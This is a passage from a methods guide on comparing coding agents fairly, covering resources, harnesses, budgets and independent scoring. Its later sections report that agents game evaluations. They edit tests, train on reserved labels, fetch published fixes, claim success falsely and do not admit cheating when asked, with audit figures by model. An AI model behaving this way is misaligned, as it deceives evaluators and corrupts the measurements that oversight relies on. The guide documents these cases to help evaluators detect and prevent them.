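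Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench tasks ten times at each memory setting, up to five times the baseline. Scores again rose with memory, but the total gain was only 1.54 points. With 2,270 runs per setting, run-to-run variation gives this difference a standard error of at most 1.5 points, so chance could explain part of it.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the container is killed, set close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the specified amount. The p-value of 0.40 doesn't prove that 1x and 3x are equivalent, and a real difference of two points would matter in a close comparison, so both agents should have the same guarantee and limit even within this range. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points until the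 setups are documented and matched. It found that the effect went in the same direction in several of its own models, but had not rigorously tested other companies' models.

Where a task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 had too little time, memory or processing power, Buchanan and colleagues generally allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier needed. This ensures that the task is possible, but an agent whose approach needs more resources than the reference solution can still run out.

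Processor and memory limits can also interact. One task in Z.ai's repair built software with one parallel process per visible processor core, and it ran out of memory on a machine with many cores. Z.ai fixed this by limiting the number of cores visible to the task.

### Time limits and shared machines

More than half of the failed runs that Buchanan and colleagues examined on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had reached the time limit. The share was 68 percent for Claude Code and 18 percent for Gemini CLI, although these harnesses ran different models.

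With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2 under the standard time limit. Most of that gap disappeared when the limit was 32 times as long. With GPT-5.4 mini, the longer limit reduced a 30-point gap to five points. Codex's lead therefore came mostly from speed. A buyer may want that speed, but the claim should then be that Codex solves more tasks within a given time.

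Elapsed time also depends on things unrelated to the agent. A hosted model answers more slowly when its servers are busy, and tests take longer when several runs compete for the same processor. Either delay can cause a timeout in a run that would otherwise have succeeded. In their main study of the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran four containers at a time on 16-core machines, with four cores for each container. They also limited the processor time used by the agent's Python programs, so slow answers from the model didn't count against that limit.

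For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then choosing settings that did not affect the final scores. Frontier models rarely or never reach the flat eight-hour limit, though Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet 5's running times varied a lot, and its leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

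Some runs end because the infrastructure failed, rather than the agent. In their analysis of failures, Buchanan and colleagues removed runs with errors such as crashed containers and interrupted model services, which made up about 27 percent of the total. Removing so many can bias a comparison, because longer runs are more likely to hit a fault, so the removed runs may come mostly from hard tasks or from the slower agent. It is better to repeat such runs, choosing them by the logged error and not by the agent or the score.

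Sometimes a whole task won't run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 tasks are worth 4.6 percentage points on the full benchmark. A comparison with an agent that attempted all 500 should use only the 477 tasks scored for both.

### Which changes make old results unusable

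Repairs improve a benchmark but can make older scores incomparable with newer ones. The table gives typical reasons for each change in Terminal-Bench's version number and what the change means for old runs.

| Part that changes | Typical reasons | Old runs |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0 to 4.0) | New tasks, different instructions, more memory for the agent | Run the agents again |
| Second (4.0 to 4.1) | A correction to a verifier that was too strict or could be cheated | Grade the saved work again |
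| Third | Better documentation, or fixing the version of a moving dependency | Keep the results |

Version 4.0 changed the resources and the set of tasks, so it required new runs. The rule in the last row doesn't account for packages that changed before their versions were pinned. If a package changed in June and the maintainers pin its version in July, runs from May may have used the older package. Pinning the version doesn't remove that difference, so a team should check what its old runs installed.

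A benchmark can behave differently over time even if its version stays the same. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* notes that SWE-bench Verified is rarely updated, and that running the original dataset causes faults because dependencies have changed. Buchanan and colleagues recommend that each numbered release record a digest for every task and include a public list of changes.

Two organisations may run the same version of a benchmark differently. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifies three attempts at each Terminal-Bench 4.1 task instead of the usual five.

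### A hosted model can change under the same name

In August and September 2025, bugs in Anthropic's systems made several Claude models worse without any change to their names. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the bugs from 5 August to 4 September and lists both Claude Code and the API as affected.

The fuller account, InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), describes three faults. A routing error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Misconfigured Google TPUs (chips for running AI models) corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Neither account gives the effect on a coding benchmark.

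A fault in 16 percent of requests can affect far more than 16 percent of runs, because a coding agent calls the model repeatedly. If each request had an independent 16 percent chance of returning a faulty answer, a run with 20 requests would have a 97 percent chance of at least one. If all the requests in a run went to the same server, that chance would be closer to 16 percent.

The harness can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in its products:

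- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, Claude Code told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. In a later test, this instruction lowered the results of one evaluation by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

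The API was unaffected, so a team that called the same models through its own harness would not have encountered these changes. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Pinning the harness version would guard against some such changes, and setting the effort level explicitly would guard against a new default.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an OpenAI team's investigation into reports that Codex had become worse. The team found no single major fault that would explain them. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using it. A bug that sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that let a company turn on a change without releasing a new version.

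Independent measurements suggest that unannounced changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of each model's next-token probabilities on 189 hosted model services over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models. Two providers declined to give details when asked, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. The method detects changes in probabilities, which may not affect an agent's ability to fix bugs.

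*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a service's configuration can change even while it keeps a dated model label such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and the provider will still regard it as the same model.

Teams can watch for such changes with the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. With these prompts, even a tiny change in the model can noticeably change how often each token appears. The method needs only the model's ordinary output and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of its kind. If the answers shift during a study, the team knows that something changed, but it needs the agents' scores to find out whether the change mattered.

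Freezing the serving system completely requires running the model on one's own hardware. This is possible with open-weight models, but the result then applies to that installation and not to a hosted service running the same model.

### Mixing the runs

When a team can't prevent a change, it can schedule the runs so that the change affects both agents equally. Suppose the team runs agent A only on Monday and agent B only on Thursday, and on Wednesday the hosting company makes an update that lowers every agent's success rate by three points. Two equally good agents will then score about three points apart, however many runs each gets. If the team instead does half of each agent's runs before the update and half after, both agents lose about 1.5 points and the difference between them is unaffected.

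A simple schedule does this in four steps:

1. For every task and every repeat, pair one run of A with one run of B.
2. Put the pairs in random order and spread them over all the machines and several days.
3. Run both halves of a pair on the same machine, close together in time, and choose at random which agent goes first.
4. Save the random seed and the schedule so that others can check them.

Pairing works better than shuffling all the runs together. On a day with 100 runs, a shuffle could easily give agent A 42 runs and agent B 58, whereas complete pairs always give each agent 50. Running the two agents in a pair close together in time also reduces the effect of daily variation in a hosted service. Anthropic saw pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic, but it did not measure the effect.

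In their main study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran every agent on every machine, so a faster machine could not favour one agent. Their later test of a larger model, GLM-5.3, was less protected because its runs took place a day after those with GLM-5.3 Flash. To check for drift, they compared the first and second halves of the GLM-5.3 runs and found the same average to four decimal places. This suggests that the service was stable during those runs, but the comparison can't detect a change just before they began. They also checked an earlier, smaller comparison in which the two models' runs had overlapped in time. The larger model had gained 0.0075 there, close to the 0.0091 of the main result, but that earlier gain was only 1.7 standard errors from zero. They consider a change at the service an unlikely explanation for the larger model's gain but can't exclude it.

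Mixing the agents' runs over time can't remove all the bias when the agents use models from different companies, because a fault at one company affects only one agent. If agent A's runs are spread evenly over ten days and its success rate drops by ten points on one of them, its average drops by one point. If all its runs had fallen on that day, its average would have dropped by ten. Spreading the runs over more days reduces the bias and makes a bad day easier to notice. The claim should include the dates of the runs, because it describes the two services as they were then.

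The agents must also not slow each other down. If both call models through the same account, an agent that sends many requests can use up the shared rate limit and delay the other. Separate accounts with equal limits prevent this.

### What to log

Most of these problems don't show up in a final score, so every run needs its own record. The invented entries below show how much detail is useful.

| Field | Example |
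|---|---|
| Task | `fix-git`, Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the digests of the task and its container image |
| Harness | Claude Code 2.1.268, automatic updates off, configuration file saved |
| Model | The name requested, the name the service returned, the provider and every setting sent |
| Machine | Machine 3, with 4 cores, 8 GB guaranteed, a limit of 24 GB and three other runs at the same time |
| Schedule | Pair 212, agent B first, 14:02 to 14:31 UTC on 3 November |
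| Downloads | Every package installed, with its version and source |
| Model service | 46 requests, two errors, one retry, median response time of 6 seconds |
| Peak use | 5.1 GB of memory and 3.2 GB of disk |
| How the run ended | The agent stopped by itself |
| Saved work | Patch, final files, full transcript and verifier output |

The field that records how a run ended should distinguish between the agent stopping, a time limit, a memory limit and a failure of the model service. A team can then count how often each agent reached each limit, and repeat a sample of those runs with a higher limit to see whether the limit affected the comparison.

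## Giving both agents the same permissions, tools and budgets

Two agents running in identical containers can still have different permissions. One harness may let its model search the web, while the other requires a person to approve each command. Permission parity means that both agents may do the same things with the same resources and differ only in what the claim is about. If the claim is that one model beats another in a certain harness, everything except the model should match. If the claim is about two products, their tools and system prompts will differ because they are part of the products, but network access, budgets and human help should still match.

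### Network, packages and commands

An agent with web access can look up documentation that an agent without it cannot. Even equal access can be unfair if one agent looks for published fixes more often than the other. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked early SWE-bench Verified runs that had web access. DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, and Claude models in 4 of 445. The researchers discarded the results and blocked access at the network level instead of relying on the prompt to prevent it. They also switched off Claude Code's web search. Blocking the container's network does not always disable search tools, because some run on the model provider's servers.

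If only one agent can install packages, it can use a ready-made library where the other has to write the code. But banning downloads for both can still disadvantage one if its harness downloads some of its own components. OpenCode, for example, fetches its file-search program the first time it needs it. With one Qwen model on 45 hard tasks, it scored 11 percentage points (five tasks) lower offline without this program than with it already installed. A gap that small could be chance, but installing the program beforehand ensures that its absence can't affect the comparison.

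The agents don't need the same number of tools, as long as they can do the same things. The harness mini-SWE-agent gives its model only a shell, which is enough to read files, edit them and run tests. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools and, separately, its shell. With all the tools, Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. It solved 36 and 37 in two passes without the editing tools, and 34 without the shell. Weaker models may depend more on particular tools. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* that predefined tools helped models less skilled with the shell.

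### Approvals, instructions and help

Many harnesses ask a person for approval before running a risky command. In an unattended run nobody answers, so either the run waits until the time limit or the harness refuses the command. If this ruins a tenth of an agent's runs, a score that would have been 60 percent falls to 54 percent. Teams can usually turn approvals off, which is reasonable inside a disposable container.

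A harness may also have its own sandbox inside the benchmark's container. If that sandbox blocks the network or prevents writing outside the project folder, the agent has fewer permissions than the container allows. A team can check this by having each harness run the same short script, which tries to install a package, write a temporary file and open an outside web page.

Harnesses look for project instructions in different places. *Skill Roulette* (2026) tested skill files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of work. Claude Code reads these from `.claude/skills/`, while the other three harnesses in the study (Codex, OpenCode and Pi) use `.agents/skills/`. A team that put the files in only one of these folders could leave an agent without its instructions.

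Khatri's experiments, described earlier, found no large effect from context files, but more detailed material can have one. Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, had models build the same web service with and without a package of specifications, worked examples and checks. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), GPT-6 Sol passed all 178 hidden tests in all ten runs both with and without the package, which raised its cost from about $0.41 to $2.68 per run. A cheaper model passed in three of ten runs without the package and in all ten with it. Giving the package to only one agent could therefore raise its pass rate by 70 percentage points or leave it unchanged, depending on the model.

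Extra attempts also raise scores, so both agents should get the same number. An agent may retry internally, as long as its cost includes the retries and it has no access to the verifier's result.

Human help includes small things, such as typing "continue" when an agent stops to ask a question. A team could write one standard reply in advance, such as "Use your best judgement", and have a script send it to whichever agent asks. The team could instead answer neither agent.

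### Reasoning effort and context

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. *Skill Roulette* reports that on 10 October 2026 the default was medium for Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. Using the defaults tests the products as most people receive them, but may favour the model with the higher setting. Choosing "medium" for both may not be equal either, because each company defines its own levels. A team can use both defaults, both maximums, or settings that cost about the same per run, and should report its choice. It should also check that the setting takes effect. For example, Claude Code sent an effort level to Liu and Han's Qwen server, where it had no effect.

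The effect of reasoning can depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11.1 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. These figures come from two passes over 45 tasks, so the two small gains could easily be due to chance. Cost savings can also differ between harnesses. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), the same method of controlling effort cut costs by about 19 percent in Claude Code and 75 percent in DeepSeek's harness, though these results come from separate experiments.

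The context window is the amount of text a model can read at once, so a smaller window gives an agent less room for the files and test results it has seen. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) measured how much this depends on the harness by running Qwen3.6 on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in two versions of one harness. The basic version kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The modified version shortened old tool results as the window filled, warned the model when it repeated itself, and handled a few predictable command problems.

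| Context window (tokens) | Solved, basic version | Solved, modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the modified version solved 34 tasks that the basic version failed, while the reverse happened on five. Such an uneven split is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with one run per task. But the experiment tested the three changes together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from context handling. The modified version also used more than twice as many prompt tokens (80.7 million against 37.8 million), because its runs continued where the basic version's had stopped.

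The advantage disappeared with the largest window, so the result mainly applies to agents that run out of context. Fan and colleagues likewise found that context management becomes more valuable as the window shrinks. Agents with the same window can also have different amounts of working space, because their system prompts and tool definitions differ in length. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) puts Claude Code's at about 12,800 tokens, which would take up more than 60 percent of Lewis's smallest window. A minimal harness with one shell tool needed only 240 tokens.

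### A common harness or each maker's own

If both models run in the same harness, a difference between harnesses can't explain the difference in their scores. But the shared harness may suit one model better, especially if the other model's maker tuned it to a different harness. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained on one harness's runs could lose up to 29 points in a different harness.

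The software company Ramp tested models in their makers' harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a shell. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) lists some of the results:

| Model | Maker's harness | Generic harness |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% |

GPT-6.1 Terra beats Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each model runs in its maker's harness, but trails by 10.6 points in the generic one. The blog's author suggests that strong models don't need their own harness. But these four models are among those with the largest and smallest losses, so chance has probably exaggerated the contrast.

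In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found no clear advantage for the model makers' own harnesses. On 80 private tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent with Anthropic's harness and 50.0 percent with a neutral one called deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 percent with OpenAI's harness and 54.4 percent with deepagents. The 95 percent intervals allow a difference of several points either way. The average for Opus 4.8 may hide opposite effects, since Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind deepagents on repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the results, so these effects need a new test.

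Testing each agent in its maker's harness evaluates the products buyers will use, whereas a test in a third harness may not predict how those products will perform. But a test of whole products can't show whether a difference in results came from the model, the tools or the prompts.

A comparison can also easily give one product better settings than the other. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, describes how a company's launch table may show its new model in the newest harness at the highest effort, next to older or lower-effort scores for its rivals. For Opus 5 on AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9 percent and Meta 50.3 percent. Marie attributes gaps this large to differences in the setup, such as the harness, tools, budget or scoring.

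The choice of harness should depend on the claim being tested. A company that needs a model for its own harness should test the models in that harness, while a company buying a finished product should test the finished products. A general claim that one model is better at coding needs evidence from several harnesses.

### How much the harness matters

*HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired seven models with three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that each pairing made three attempts at 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, and that the harness affected cost far more than success. Tunguz (2026), in *The Harness Margin Opportunity*, reports no significant difference in quality in any of the study's 42 comparisons between harnesses. However, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71 percent less to run in Pi than in Claude Code.

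With only 30 tasks, these comparisons could have missed sizeable differences. If results changed between runs as often as in Liu and Han's study, a true difference would have to be roughly ten points for a comparison of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Some models also scored too close to perfect for the harness to make much difference to their scores. In *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026), Fable 5 passed about 97 percent of tasks in all three harnesses, although it cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi.

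Liu and Han provide stronger evidence because they used more tasks and repeated many of the runs. They tested four models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on about 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the 90 percent interval ruled out a gap of more than five points. They used seven models on the 45 hard tasks, where changing the harness altered the result of 13 percent of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same agent also altered 13 percent, while changing the model altered 26 percent.

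*How good is your harness?* found, in a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, that choosing the best harness mattered about as much as choosing the best model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models have similar ability.

These conclusions can all be right, because the size of a harness effect depends on which harnesses and models are in the study. One poor harness greatly increases the range, and a group of similar models makes the choice of model seem less important. Much of an apparent harness effect may also come from the adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one.

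### Testing each model in each harness

A crossed design runs every model in every harness, which lets researchers separate the model's effect from the harness's. If model A comes from the maker of harness X and model B from the maker of harness Y, a crossed design runs both models in both harnesses.

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 52% | 58% |

With each model in its maker's own harness (A in X, B in Y), A scores 60 percent and B scores 58. With both models in X, A leads by eight points, and with both in Y, B leads by eight. Each model averages 55 percent across the two harnesses. Harness X averages 56 percent and Y averages 54, and this difference accounts for all of A's two-point lead in the makers' own harnesses.

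An interaction occurs when the effect of changing the model depends on the harness. Its size is the difference between the two model gaps:

(A in X − B in X) − (A in Y − B in Y) = (60 − 52) − (50 − 58) = 16 points.

With an interaction this large, A is as good as B on average across the harnesses, but not for anyone who uses only one of them.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences because they combine the errors of four scores instead of two. If each score has an independent run-to-run standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error is 2.1 points for the difference between two scores and 3.0 points for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the difference takes twice as many runs of each pairing.

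Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found an interaction between model and agent in their flight-delay task. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average AUC by 0.0152 in pi (from 0.7361 to 0.7513) but by 0.0055 in OpenCode (from 0.7400 to 0.7455). OpenCode therefore scored higher with the smaller model, and pi scored higher with the larger one. The difference between the two gains, 0.0097, is 3.3 standard errors from zero, but the researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance. On flights from the following year, the difference shrank to 0.0023, or 1.3 standard errors.

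Liu and Han also found that the best harness depends on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek on the larger set, those two harnesses were less than two points apart, so a harness effect may not carry over to other tasks either.

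Running one company's harness with another company's model can be difficult because commercial harnesses send requests in different formats. In *Skill Roulette*, a service called OpenRouter translated the requests so that Claude Code could use an OpenAI model and Codex could use an Anthropic one. Translation can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's coding ability. In one of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's pairings, three Codex runs never started because the gateway rejected the request format. A team should test each connection on a few easy tasks before the main runs.

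### When equal limits are not equal treatment

The same token cap can restrict some harnesses more than others because they use tokens at different rates. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, the average run with GLM-5.3-Flash used about 6.6 million input tokens in Claude Code, 3.7 million in mini-SWE-agent and 1.9 million in OpenCode. A cap of three million would let the average OpenCode run finish but stop the average Claude Code run before it had used half the tokens it needed. Much of the difference comes from the fixed instructions sent with every step, which take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens may hold more text for one model than for another.

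A cap on steps can favour one harness over another. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took an average of 141 steps per task and Claude Code took 104, so mini-SWE-agent would reach the cap sooner. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) limited Goose and OpenHands to 40 turns but couldn't limit OpenCode, which has no such setting. Between 12 and 29 percent of OpenCode's runs, depending on the model, would have hit that limit. Vats and Golev treat these controls as part of each product, which is reasonable for a claim about products but leaves the budgets unequal.

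Results can also depend on how limits are handled. When the length cap cut off a response from Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Liu and Han reran 73 tasks on which OpenCode had reached the cap. With a higher cap, its successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, but this gain could be chance (p = 0.076). Of 81 runs that Arjmandi cancelled at the time limit, 22 had already produced a patch that passed the tests. The plan should specify whether such patches count.

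A money budget is often fairer for a buyer, since each agent can spend the same amount in its own way. It needs fixed prices, a rule for cached input and reliable token counts. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But Goose's figure with Qwen 3.6 Plus works out at only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few to include the instructions and conversation that a harness normally resends each time. Some of the 40-fold gap may therefore come from differences in counting.

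When no single budget is the obvious choice, a team can report a cost-performance curve. It runs each agent at several effort levels or spending limits and plots pass@1 against the average cost per run. In this invented example, the curves cross:

| Average cost per run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40% | 30% |
| $1.00 | 50% | 48% |
| $2.00 | 54% | 60% |

If the scores change steadily between these points, A is better below about $1.25 and B is better above it. Testing at only one budget would have shown which agent was better at that budget, but not that the ranking reverses at another.

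Even a single measurement of score and cost per agent can rule out some choices. In Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, which ran Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations, Claude Code and a configuration called DSH Creator both passed 63.3 percent of 30 runs, but the median cost per task was $18.34 for Claude Code and $3.28 for DSH Creator. Which configuration is cheapest also depends on how cost is defined. Exo Harness had the lowest median cost per task, but OpenCode had the lowest median cost per successful task.

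A team can estimate success rates at lower budgets from finished runs by checking which ones had succeeded before reaching each lower limit. This needs no new runs, but it assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under that limit. An agent told it has only $0.50 to spend may read fewer files and start editing sooner, so a claim about a particular budget needs new runs under that budget.

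## Keeping the scoring independent

Two agents can work under equal conditions and still get unfair scores if the person or program that decides which runs succeeded isn't independent. The agent should have no influence over the verifier. A language model acting as judge shouldn't favour work by its own family of models. Someone other than the company that sells an agent should also measure it.

### Scoring out of the agent's reach

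A coding agent usually ends a run by saying that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. It says this whether or not the fix works, so the message isn't evidence of success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted finished work in all of its runs, but an external check accepted only 44 percent of it.

Agents' accounts of their own rule-breaking are also unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models that had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks whether they had done anything prohibited. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described the attempt as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too.

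A team can avoid relying on the agent by rescoring the delivered code in a clean environment:

1. When the run ends, copy out the patch and shut down the container.
2. Start a new container from the original image.
3. Apply the patch, then restore the official version of every test file and scoring script.
4. Run tests that the agent never had, and save their output.

The third step matters because agents sometimes edit the tests. In a 2025 review of its logs, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found that five models had done this on a few tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The edits didn't help them, because the benchmark restores the test files before grading. Epoch AI also grades with the original tests, so its prompt tells models not to modify them. Without that instruction, an agent might rename a function, update the tests to match, and fail for a change that was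 otherwise sound. Both agents in a comparison should get the same instruction.

If an agent has the tests, it can write code that passes them and does little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately, then used hidden tests to check the same features in combination. Every frontier agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests could distinguish the agents. Smaller models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores.

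Such a gap doesn't prove that an agent was gaming the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that code can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without any rule-breaking, for example because of an honest mistake. The run fails either way, but only rule-breaking belongs in a compliance report.

Hidden tests can also accept bad work. CAISI found five SWE-bench Verified tasks that o4-mini had passed with patches that clearly didn't solve the problem. One patch switched off the check that reported the error. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that project maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests. The agents that wrote these patches dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

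### Rule-breaking among the best scores

Clean rescoring can't catch every violation, because an agent can break the rules and still deliver code that works. In the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven highest-scoring runs mentioned earlier.

Five of the ten programs trained on a labelled file that the rules reserved for evaluation, and they scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were asked to predict, and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

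None of these runs had access to the hidden flights. The programs trained on the extra file may really predict delays better, because they had more training data, some of it from the same year as the hidden flights. But the compliant runs didn't use that data, so the scores aren't comparable.

With GLM-5.3 Flash, five of Hermes's 52 runs broke the rules, compared with one of OpenCode's. Excluding these six runs reversed the ranking. Hermes's average was higher over all runs, at 0.7427 to OpenCode's 0.7417, but OpenCode led by 0.7400 to 0.7379 over compliant runs only. Both leads are small enough to be chance.

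The researchers ran two automatic checks on every program to find the violations. One followed the evaluation labels through the code to see whether any model trained on them, and the other looked for statistics computed from the prediction batch. They then read each flagged program and cleared seven. A simpler check, flagging any run whose evaluation score was more than 0.03 above its hidden score, would have excluded two compliant runs and missed two that had trained on the labels.

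They consider prevention better than detection. Agents can't train on the evaluation labels if they can only reach them through a service that returns a score. A program is using the rest of the batch if its prediction for one flight changes when the other flights in the batch change.

CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare violations and recommends using AI tools to help review transcripts. If 3.2 percent of runs break the rules, as in the flight-delay study, a reviewer who reads 20 random runs has about a 50 percent chance of seeing no violation.

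### From o3 to current models

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as an early example of a few violations changing a result. METR found cheating in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those attempts as successes would have put o3 well above human experts.

Newer models have cheated more often on some tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* estimates that at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

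*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. It counted a violation only if the transcript showed how the agent got around the task, that the agent did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. The table gives the share of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks with at least one violation.

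| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rate rose with newer models and then fell sharply, so a team can't assume that a stronger agent will cheat more or less than a weaker one. AISI also found no clear trend with capability, although every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes.

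Violations on this scale can reverse a comparison. Fable 5 passed all 49 tasks examined, and Fable 5.1 passed 36. If every task with a violation counts as a failure, Fable 5 drops to 13 passes and Fable 5.1 to 32. This is only an illustration, because the set contains only tasks that Fable 5 passed, the set-ups differed, and one attempt with a violation was enough to flag the whole task.

How evaluators score violations matters as much as finding them. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. Counting cheating runs as failures gave 11.3 hours, dropping them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. At 11.3 hours, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers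 couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Dropping the runs left no data for several of the longest tasks, so the 95 percent interval for the middle figure spanned 13 to 11,400 hours. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which is sensible for comparing agents because it doesn't reward cheating. But this can underestimate ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it.

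When many runs break the same rule, it is better to close the loophole and rerun both agents on the affected tasks. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one known route to an answer sometimes left another open, so they tested each fix against both the recorded cheat and new runs. They also checked that a legitimate solution still passed.

### When the judge is a language model

A transcript audit like this one uses language models as judges, and some benchmarks also use them to grade the agents' work. A judge that favours its own model family can give one agent an unfair lead, but a judge may also rate its family's work highly because the work is good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) distinguishes bias from deserved high scores by comparing the judge's scores with trusted judgments of the same answers.

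For code, test results can play that role. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) defines a judge's bias towards a model as the average of the judge's verdict minus the test result, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If five of ten programs pass the tests and the judge accepts seven, the bias is +0.2. When two agents are compared,

measured gap = true gap + (bias towards A − bias towards B).

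A judge that scores both agents ten points too high doesn't change the gap between them, but one that scores A ten points too high and B two points too high shifts the gap by eight points in A's favour.

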